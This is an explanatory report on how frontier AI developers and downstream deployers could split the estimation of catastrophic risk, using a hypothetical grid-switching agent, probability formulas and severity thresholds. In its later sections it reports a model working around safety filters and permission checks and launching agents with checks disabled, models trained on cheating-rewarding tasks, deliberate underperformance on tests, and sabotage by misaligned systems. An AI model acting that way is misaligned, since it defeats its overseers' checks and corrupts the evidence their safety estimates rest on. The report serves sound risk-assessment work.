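# Dividing the estimation of catastrophic AI risk between frontier developers and downstream deployers

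## The parties and the quantity being estimated

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence system contributes to very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, the collapse of an electricity grid or a system escaping the control of the people who run it. Two groups of organisations are in a position to estimate it. Frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know what a model can do in tests and what safeguards are in place. Deployers, the far more numerous organisations that use those models, know which tools and machines a model can reach, who gives it instructions and what else would fail if it went wrong. Neither group has all the information needed for an estimate, and as of late 2026, laws and company policies only partly settle how the two should divide the work.

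### An agent at an electricity company

In a hypothetical but ordinary supply chain, a frontier developer trains a model and sells access to it through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its output. A software vendor buys that access and builds an agent, a program in which the model plans a task, operates software tools and acts on the results without a person directing each step. An electricity company buys the agent and uses it to schedule maintenance and draft switching orders, the commands that open and close circuit breakers across its network. A control-room engineer approves each order before it takes effect. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre.

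The cloud company is the host. It supplies the computers, and sometimes the storefront where customers buy access, but does not change the model. The engineer is the end user. The electricity company and the vendor are both deployers, because the electricity company uses the model in an internal process and the vendor uses it in a product. If the vendor also fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on data the vendor chooses, such as records of past grid faults, the vendor becomes a downstream developer as well. The electricity company then runs a model that differs from the one the frontier developer tested.

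How much a deployer must modify a model to become a developer is disputed. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that a company should count as a developer only if its fine-tuning significantly changes the model's risks, as removing safety layers would. They acknowledge the drawback that the company has to test the model to find out whether the risks have changed that much.

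California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, draws the line by computing power instead. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts roughly five to eight companies under the law's jurisdiction. The statute's use of "deploy" can mislead, because it means making a model available to a third party. Under that definition the frontier developer deploys the model and the electricity company only uses it, whereas in the more common usage, which Hacker and colleagues follow, the electricity company is the deployer.

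One company can hold several of these roles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives Microsoft and Google as examples of firms that both produce AI systems and provide them to others. Every frontier developer also becomes a deployer once its own staff start to rely on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, where the company trains and tests a model in a sealed environment, from internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and external deployment to everyone else. Internal deployment can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names the major AI companies as the most likely place for near-term sabotage by a misaligned system (one whose goals depart from its makers' intentions), because a model at work there might influence the training of its successors and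 the evidence about their safety.

Gaps occur where one party's work joins another's. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way for organisations to list the components they depend on or to decide who is responsible for the interfaces between them. Suppose the vendor's agent has a setting that lets routine switching orders through without the engineer's approval. The frontier developer may not know the setting exists, and the electricity company may assume someone upstream tested it.

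### Probability and severity

Safety engineers describe a risk by two quantities, the probability of a harmful event and the severity of the harm if it happens. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. If faulty switching has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $2 billion, the expected loss is $2 million a year. The product is useful for comparing options but poor at describing catastrophes, since it gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same value as one certain death. An estimate of catastrophic risk therefore has to include both the probability and the severity.

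The probability also needs a denominator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the average probability of a failure per flight hour as the number of times engineers expect it over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. AI has no settled equivalent. "One in a million" could mean per request, per customer per year, or per model over its commercial life. The choice matters because, at one harmful event per million requests, a model that handles a billion requests a day would produce a thousand such events daily.

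### Estimating, setting the tolerable level, deciding to proceed

Estimating a risk, setting a tolerable level of risk and deciding whether to proceed are separate steps, though people discussing AI often conflate them. In the sequence that Ziosi and colleagues take from established risk management, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then measures the risk, then compares the two and decides. Only the measurement is empirical. Setting a tolerable level is a value judgement, on which the people exposed to the harm have at least as good a claim to be heard as the engineers. The decision to proceed also depends on the benefits and the alternatives.

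In British nuclear power, the company estimates the risk, and the regulator sets the targets and grants the licence. For a new reactor design, EDF Energy estimated the risk that accidents would pose to a member of the public and compared the result with numerical targets that the safety regulator had published. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities Introduction*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR.

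A frontier developer can carry out the whole risk assessment itself. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company meets new legal requirements, OpenAI assesses its own model, defines the tiers used to judge the result, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An electricity company that buys OpenAI's agent therefore accepts a judgement about tolerable risk that it had no part in making, and it may have good reason to want a stricter one.

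The remaining risk has a name, residual risk: the level after safeguards, as opposed to the inherent risk before them. In the electricity case the engineer's approval is a safeguard. If one draft order in 10,000 is dangerous and the engineer catches 95 per cent of those, the residual rate is one in 200,000. (That holds only as long as the engineer goes on reading the orders.)

Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Developers use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Companies that name a year also differ on which one. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with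 the best AI models of 2023.

When each developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market instead of a fixed baseline, total risk can climb without anybody reporting a large increase. If every release adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it prevents little harm if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. But an electricity company deciding how much to spend on protecting its grid needs an estimate of total risk.

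### What counts as a catastrophe

Severity is also hard to estimate because there is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". Aviation engineers use the word for a failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, according to Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company. AI companies and lawmakers mostly set higher thresholds, which differ from one another by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI alone has two definitions, since it keeps an older policy of its own, the *Preparedness Framework*, with a far higher threshold than the framework it wrote for legal compliance.

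| Document | Harm to people | Damage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in the copy by AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident of a listed kind |
| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident; the figures illustrate a wider class of severe harms |
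| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, Anthropic | No figure | No figure | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

Legislators and developers chose these thresholds and have changed them. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the number at more than 100 people, twice the final figure, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to "many individuals", where the later version refers to thousands. That definition may change again, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Anthropic states that it uses "catastrophic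 risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

Under SB 53, the kind of incident matters as much as the number of deaths and the amount of property damage. The model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engage, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Suppose the switching agent, with the approval step turned off, misreads a fault record and blacks out a region in winter, killing sixty people and causing $3 billion in property damage. Both figures exceed the statutory thresholds. The electricity company's customers would presumably call this a catastrophe, but on a plain reading it is not one under SB 53, because the agent made a mistake rather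 than attacking anyone or evading anyone's control. The blackout also falls well short of the Preparedness Framework's bar and of Anthropic's examples.

Suppose both parties publish estimates. The developer puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe involving its model at one in 100,000, using Anthropic's definition. The electricity company puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe involving its agent at one in 2,000, using the definition in California's SB 53. The second number is fifty times the first, but the two do not conflict, and a reader cannot tell from them which party is more worried. Anthropic's definition is narrower, but some events could meet it without meeting California's, such as a gradual destabilisation of global systems with no single incident. We therefore cannot assume that a catastrophe under the narrower definition is no more probable than one under the wider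 definition.

Converting one estimate into the other would require a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of harm. Suppose harm is measured only in deaths, and the probability of more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), a shape that fits many kinds of disaster. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 5,000 then divides the probability by 100^*a*, which is 10 if *a* is one half and 100 if *a* is one. The conversion therefore depends heavily on *a*, which someone would also have to estimate.

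### Tolerable probabilities and capability thresholds

Regulators in other dangerous industries have set numerical risk thresholds. For large aircraft, the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Sassofia (2024) restates this limit from the European standards, and Ziosi and colleagues trace it to American guidance from 1988. Less severe failures are allowed to be more likely. For British nuclear plants, Ziosi and colleagues report that a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

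The British approach grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, after which Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. It did so in HSE (1988). According to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, an operator may exceed the regulator's basic safety levels if it makes an extremely robust case that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

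Frontier developers mostly set their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards and stand in for levels of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That description includes no probability of an attack and no estimate of the damage. OpenAI does write that it estimates the severity and probability of several kinds of harm, but the tiers it uses to do so also describe capabilities.

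A December 2026 proposal would use a measure further removed from harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared industry limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories.

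Developers have a fair defence of the substitution. Aviation's definition of an "event", as Sassofia gives it, excludes sabotage, whereas much of catastrophic AI risk comes from people who intend harm and will adapt to safeguards. Aviation regulators also do without probabilities where circumstances vary too much. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability analysis, on the ground that nobody can determine the probability of so many different evacuation scenarios, and accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A capability threshold that triggers specified safeguards looks much like the FAA's approach.

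A capability threshold reflects little about where the model is used. A model meets or misses a cyber threshold whether the vendor connects it to a bakery's order book or to circuit breakers, and whether or not an engineer approves its commands. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the context that determines its likelihood. A developer can truthfully report that its model is below every threshold, and the electricity company will still have no figure for the risk to its grid.

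## The factors in an estimate and who holds evidence on each

To produce such a figure, someone has to describe how the harm would come about, split the description into steps and put a number on each one. Safety engineers call this risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces its large-scale use to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents. It became more widely used after 1979, when a chain of equipment failures and human errors damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. Engineers had struggled to predict that kind of sequence with the older method, which tested a plant against a fixed list of severe accidents.

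A blackout involving a switching agent would probably take several failures in a row, some in the frontier developer's model and some at the electricity company. Estimating the probability of the blackout requires estimating the probability of each failure.

### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps: choosing scenarios, breaking each into measurable parts, estimating the risk without AI, choosing measurements of AI ability, estimating how that ability changes each part, and combining the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to people who use AI in cyberattacks. Both papers were published in December 2025, largely by one research organisation, SaferAI.

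Each scenario names an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers started from lists that allow 560 combinations, dropped those that were rare, unrealistic or near-duplicates, and modelled nine. These range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. In two scenarios, skilled attackers break into the office computers of an infrastructure facility and move from there to the systems that control its machinery, an attack that an electricity company would recognise.

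For every scenario the calculation has the same form:

*expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as gaining entry or moving between machines. They treat an attack as successful only if every step succeeds, and they estimate each step on the assumption that the one before it worked. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it works about 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, that figure rises to about 35 per cent.

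Murray and colleagues next fill in the formula for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, relying on historical frequencies, past cases and review by specialists. To test whether a reviewer would notice a bad number, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, and he objected to all three.

To include AI ability in an estimate, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. No data link scores on either benchmark to the amount of real-world crime, so the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate the link. They typically asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had full access to a model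 and a given task was the hardest the model could reliably solve.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each of five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They revised their answers after discussing them in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One scenario could require 50 such estimates from each person, so the panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

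In the last step, a computer draws one value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's figures are never mixed with an optimist's. The output is a spread of possible annual losses in dollars.

### How far to trust the results

With the best AI of October 2025, the modelled risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase, and all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. This weakens the case for giving the whole estimate to the party that knows the most important factor.

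Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their own checks support that caution. In the ransomware scenario, which both the human panel and the language model estimated, the two agreed on probabilities to within 6 per cent on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. When the figures were multiplied together, the panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The panel's estimates also contained lapses, such as one expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers, which was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. The researchers suspect that the way the language model stated its uncertainty partly explains why AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios.

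The experts' ranges are also a limited guide to catastrophic risk, because they describe uncertainty about the average damage per attack. Rare attacks far worse than the average can account for much of the expected harm, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those attacks separately.

The cyber study also leaves out or holds fixed the two factors that matter most for dividing the work: the model's safeguards and the target's defences. It assumes that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around the safeguards. It describes targets by class, because no single network represents the rest, and it does not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Murray and colleagues note that a factor for safeguards could simply be multiplied in. An estimate for one electricity company needs that factor,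 which the frontier developer knows most about, and a factor for the defences at the company's site.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers with stolen staff passwords try to get the switching agent's model to work out a series of commands that would black out a region. They make 20 serious attempts a year, and 5 per cent of those get past the model's safeguards. The model's help then adds two percentage points to the attackers' chance of finding such a series. The company's own defences, which include the engineer's approval and relays that automatically disconnect overloaded lines, fail one time in four.

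*20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 events a year*

That is one event every 200 years on average. If each costs $2 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

| Factor | Value | Who has the best evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | No single party | Security agencies follow the attackers, the developer sees misuse across its customers, and the company sees its own logins |
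| Chance of passing the safeguards | 0.05 | Frontier developer | It builds the safeguards and can pay people to attack them |
| Added chance of success from the model | 0.02 | Frontier developer | It can run trials that compare people working with and without the model |
| Chance that defences at the site fail | 0.25 | Electricity company | It knows what the agent can reach and what else would stop a bad command |
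| Damage per event | $2 billion | Electricity company, with public authorities | The company knows who would lose power, and the authorities know what depends on it |

The number of attempts is the hardest factor to assign, because attackers do not publish their plans and victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues suggest that later work could draw on privileged data, such as the incident records of Google's security teams. Google is also a frontier developer, so it holds evidence on three of the factors, but most developers have no comparable security business.

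If the vendor fine-tunes the model, it has to measure the strength of the safeguards and the added chance of success again.

The result of 0.005 is only the marginal risk. Suppose the same attackers would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a workable series of commands without the model. That gives 20 × 0.001 × 0.25, or another 0.005 events a year, for a total of 0.01. The developer could fairly report that its model adds one event in 200 years, but the electricity company has to prepare for one in 100.

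Who holds the evidence also depends on the scenario. In the blackout caused by an honest mistake, one draft order in 10,000 is dangerous and the engineer misses 5 per cent of those, as before. If the agent drafts 10,000 orders a year and the relays fail to contain one in ten of the dangerous orders that get through, the result is again 0.005 events a year. But this time the electricity company can measure almost everything itself, including the rate of dangerous drafts, by keeping the drafts and checking them. At the other extreme, someone who asks a developer's own chat service for help with a pathogen never uses another company's systems, so the developer holds most of the evidence that any company has.

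Murray and colleagues warn that people who separately estimate narrow pieces of a chain of events may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined figure may not correspond to any coherent attack. In the worked example, the developer might test its safeguards against amateurs while the electricity company tests its defences against professionals. Even if both consider the same mixture of attackers, those who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest. If the site's defences fail against them half the time, rather than the quarter measured for the average attacker, the risk is double the combined estimate, even though each party measured its own factor correctly for the average attacker. The electricity company therefore needs to estimate how its defences would perform against people who have got past the safeguards and have the model's help.

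### What a guess costs

If the frontier developer makes the estimate alone, it knows that 5 per cent of attempts pass its safeguards, but it has never seen the site, where the defences might fail one time in twenty or every time. If the electricity company makes the estimate alone, it knows its own defences but can only guess that between 1 and 30 per cent of attempts pass the safeguards. The other factors in the table have the same values as in the worked example.

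| Chance of passing safeguards | Chance that site defences fail | Events a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.005 | $10 million |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | $2 million |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | $40 million |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.001 | $2 million |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | $60 million |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | $0.4 million |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 | $240 million |

The developer's estimate could fall anywhere between $2 million and $40 million, a 20-fold range. The electricity company's could fall between $2 million and $60 million, a 30-fold range, and that flatters the company, since it would have to guess the model's added help as well. An outsider who knows neither factor faces a 600-fold range. If each party tells the other one number, the answer is $10 million. (How they might do that, and what stops them, is a matter for a later section.)

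People who lack evidence on a factor often assume the worst, which may be tolerable for a single factor. A developer that assumes no defences at the site overstates the loss by a factor of four. If the electricity company also assumes the weakest plausible safeguards, the errors multiply and the estimate is $240 million, 24 times too high. A company that believed that figure might abandon a useful tool or spend heavily on protection it does not need.

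In practice both guesses are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Suppose each range contains the true value with 90 per cent probability, the errors are independent, and each factor roughly follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The widths of the ranges then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, measured in logarithms:

*√((ln 30)² + (ln 20)²) ≈ 4.53, and e^4.53 ≈ 93*

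The outsider's 90 per cent range is therefore about 93-fold. Learning only how well the site's defences work cuts it to 30-fold, and learning only how well the safeguards work cuts it to 20-fold. On these figures, an outsider who could get only one of the two numbers should ask the developer how strong its safeguards are. If the range for the site's defences were the wider of the two, the outsider should ask about those defences instead.

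### Adding up across deployers

Good estimates for every site would still leave open how much risk all the sites carry together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each correctly puts its chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 a year. Murray and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one of several independent routes to harm succeeds, and it applies equally well to separate companies:

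*1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995*

The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over 20 years. Each company could reasonably treat its own share as negligible, but a government would have good reason not to treat the total that way.

Adding the companies' figures can also overstate the total. If every company counts attempts by the same criminal gangs, but each gang has time to attack only a few companies a year, the total will include more attacks than the gangs could carry out. Someone has to compare the counts before adding them.

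Treating the companies as independent when they all run the same model causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose a flaw in that model costs each of the 1,000 companies $5 million. The total is $5 billion, five times the damage threshold in California's SB 53, yet no single company would call its own loss catastrophic. A company that looked only for catastrophes at its own site would leave the flaw out of its estimate.

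The expected total loss is the same whether or not companies' failures are connected. When each of 1,000 companies has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $5 million, the expected total is $50 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer a loss in a typical year, and a year in which 200 do, for a total of $1 billion, is practically impossible. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, all 1,000 companies suffer a loss together in one year out of 100 on average, and none does in the other years. To tell these situations apart, someone needs to know what the companies' systems have in common.

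*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) lists simultaneous failures across critical infrastructure and essential services among the factors that could make an AI system's effects catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues point out that people often apply a leading method for estimating cyber risk in money terms as if its factors were independent, which can understate losses that accumulate across connected systems.

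Estimates can also share a flaw. Suppose a developer's tests miss some of what its model can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect such a failure to lower every estimate that relies on the tests. If the model's added chance of success is 0.06 and the developer reported 0.02, all 1,000 companies that used the developer's figure have understated that part of their risk by a factor of three. Averaging their estimates would not correct the error, because they are all too low.

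No one is fully equipped to add up the total risk. The frontier developer can look for a shared flaw and knows roughly how many of its customers would be exposed to it, but it doesn't know what each would lose, and it knows little about its competitors' customers. An electricity company knows only about its own site. A public body could ask all of them for figures, but its total would depend on the quality of those figures. Even the cyber study could not produce a total for cyber risk, because its scenarios had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate, and covering the whole field would have taken many more of them.

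### Two rules for dividing the work

In advice to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, Barrett and colleagues proposed that each party take the tasks for which it has "substantially greater information and capability than others in the value chain". Developers of general-purpose models would, for example, assess risks that arise early in development, identify and prohibit dangerous uses, and give downstream companies the information they need. Those companies would describe the setting in which they will use the model, use the information the developer provides, and ask for more when they need it.

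The rule gives sensible answers for much of the worked example. The frontier developer estimates the strength of the safeguards and the help the model provides, and the electricity company estimates its own defences. The rule's answers also change when the parties' knowledge changes. Barrett and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often have abilities that the original lacks, and they advise downstream companies that substantially extend a model to consider following the relevant parts of the guidance for developers. In the example, the vendor would therefore test its own version.

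The rule works less well when one party has the information and another has the skill to make an estimate from it. A small electricity company may know exactly which relays would stop a bad command but employ nobody who can turn that knowledge into a probability, while the developer may have many people who could calculate the probability but don't know about the relays. Asking for more information "as needed" has a similar weakness, since the electricity company cannot ask about a gap in the safeguards if it doesn't know the gap exists.

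Someone also has to think of a scenario before anyone can estimate its factors. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The developer is better placed to imagine what a model could do, and the electricity company what could go wrong with its grid. Both might miss an attack that combines an unusual ability of the model with an unusual feature of the grid.

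The rule does not clearly assign anyone to estimate the number of attempts or to add up the risk across all deployers. No party knows substantially more than the others about the number of attempts, and none can calculate the combined risk. Barrett and colleagues do ask for an assessment of simultaneous failures across critical infrastructure, but they do not include it in their examples for either side.

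In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed a different division, with three layers of evaluation and a party mainly responsible for each. Developers test what a model can do, the builders of applications test what happens when people use it, and public bodies examine the effects on society as a whole. Simultaneous failures at 1,000 companies fit naturally in the last layer, so public bodies would be mainly responsible for adding up the risk across companies.

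The layers fit the worked example less well in other respects. The electricity company did not build the application and is not a public body, but it has the best evidence on the defences at its site. The strength of the safeguards also depends on more than one layer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the vendor decides who can log in to the agent and whether its instructions weaken the refusals. A test of the model alone could put the chance that the safeguards fail at 0.05 when the true figure for the finished product is 0.2. With the other factors unchanged, using the true figure would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $40 million a year.

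A third arrangement would have the developer do most of the work. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible system in which developers estimate the real-world harm from their models, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. The paper leaves policymakers to decide who should do the modelling. This arrangement suits cases such as the chat service, where the developer is also the deployer. For the switching agent, the developer would have to guess the site factor for every customer, and in the worked example that guess alone produces a 20-fold range.

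Barrett's and Weidinger's proposed rules are compatible. Whoever holds the evidence on a factor could estimate it, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, while a public body adds up the results across deployers, as in Weidinger's last layer. Along with a final probability, the public body would need each company's separate factors, the scenario they apply to and the name of the model involved. Otherwise it could not tell 1,000 unrelated risks from a single risk reported 1,000 times. The same body could collect evidence on attempted attacks, which is now spread among security agencies, developers and the companies under attack.

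## What developers can estimate

In the worked example, the frontier developer had the best evidence on how often attempts at misuse get past the model's safeguards and how much the model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success, because it could examine the model in ways its customers could not. Developers can learn much less from this access about what happens after the model leaves the company, and, as Anthropic found in 2026, they sometimes miss things inside the company too.

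### What a developer can see

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version during training, which has no safeguards. A developer can gather evidence on inherent risk by testing an unprotected version, and on residual risk by testing the finished product.

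An electricity company that buys Fable 5.1 can test only the finished product. If the model refuses to plan an attack on a substation, the company can't tell whether the model is capable of planning one. That matters if someone later finds a way around the refusal.

The developer also knows how it trained the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes checking training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for any that reward cheating. Anthropic fixed many faults this way but missed others, and the model trained on some of those. If training had rewarded the switching agent's model for getting around permission checks, the developer could look for the cause in its training records, while a customer could only discover the behaviour by chance.

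Training records can also miss some misalignment. Anthropic lists kinds that would leave no visible sign in the later stages of training. A model might retain a bad tendency from its initial training, learn harmful behavior from examples that each look harmless, or deliberately produce innocent-looking data.

Developers can also monitor more responses than a single deployer can. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with the checks disabled. According to the System Card, these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses monitored. A million responses could still contain up to 100 such cases, enough to study, whereas an electricity company that sends 10,000 requests a year would expect to see one at most.

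Developers can also compare misuse across customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, of which each victim would have seen only its own part. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole companies' data and demanded payment. After breaking into an energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. They also stole one victim's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

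Those cases help a developer describe realistic attackers, but they don't provide the number of attempts that the worked example needs. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. It could not include operations it missed, or those that relied only on other companies' models. Its investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they have no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. They found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). That could mean the stronger safeguards work, or that attackers had less time with the newer models or hid their activity better.

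Before a model is announced, only its developer can estimate its risk, because outside customers can hardly assess a model they don't know about. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

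### Responsibility for the risk and for the estimate

Arguments for putting duties on developers often start from this difference in access. In April 2023, when European lawmakers were deciding how their AI Act should treat general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and dozens of co-signatories published a brief on the question. They argued that a developer should not be able to pass responsibility to downstream users with a standard legal disclaimer, because those users often lack the resources and access to deal with a model's flaws, while the developer chooses the model's data and design and profits from its use.

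In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI regulation should apply to the company developing the models, rather than to particular models or uses. A company might fall under the rules because of how much it spends on AI research and development, for example. The rules would then cover its internal use of unreleased models, which rules triggered by a sale or a public release could miss.

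In a Delphi study published in 2026, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing the group's, 272 experts rated developers' responsibility for addressing AI risks between 4 and 5 out of 5. These ratings were about addressing risks, not estimating them. A developer may be responsible for addressing a risk even when deployers have the best evidence of how likely it is.

Anthropic accepts much of this for itself and its competitors. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. Developers are well placed to do all of this. None of the proposals would enable a developer to judge whether an electricity company's relays would stop a bad command, but the AI Now argument does not depend on that ability because it is about who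 should answer for a model's flaws.

### From test scores to real outcomes

The gap between a model's ability and a harmful result is clearest in biology. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but making a pathogen also requires practical work.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps with that work. Researchers assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together stand in for part of the process of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four of 77) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five of 76) in the internet-only group.

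A difference of one person does not show that AI made the novices worse, and a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, a standard statistical test would still have missed the difference roughly three times out of four. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with a modest benefit and is strong evidence only against a very large one.

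The trial also used models from mid-2025. In September 2026, the System Card stated that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The trial's results are not evidence for or against that judgement, because the model did not exist when the novices were in the laboratory. A developer could pay for another trial, but this one took about half a year to go from the laboratory to publication, and developers now release new models faster than that.

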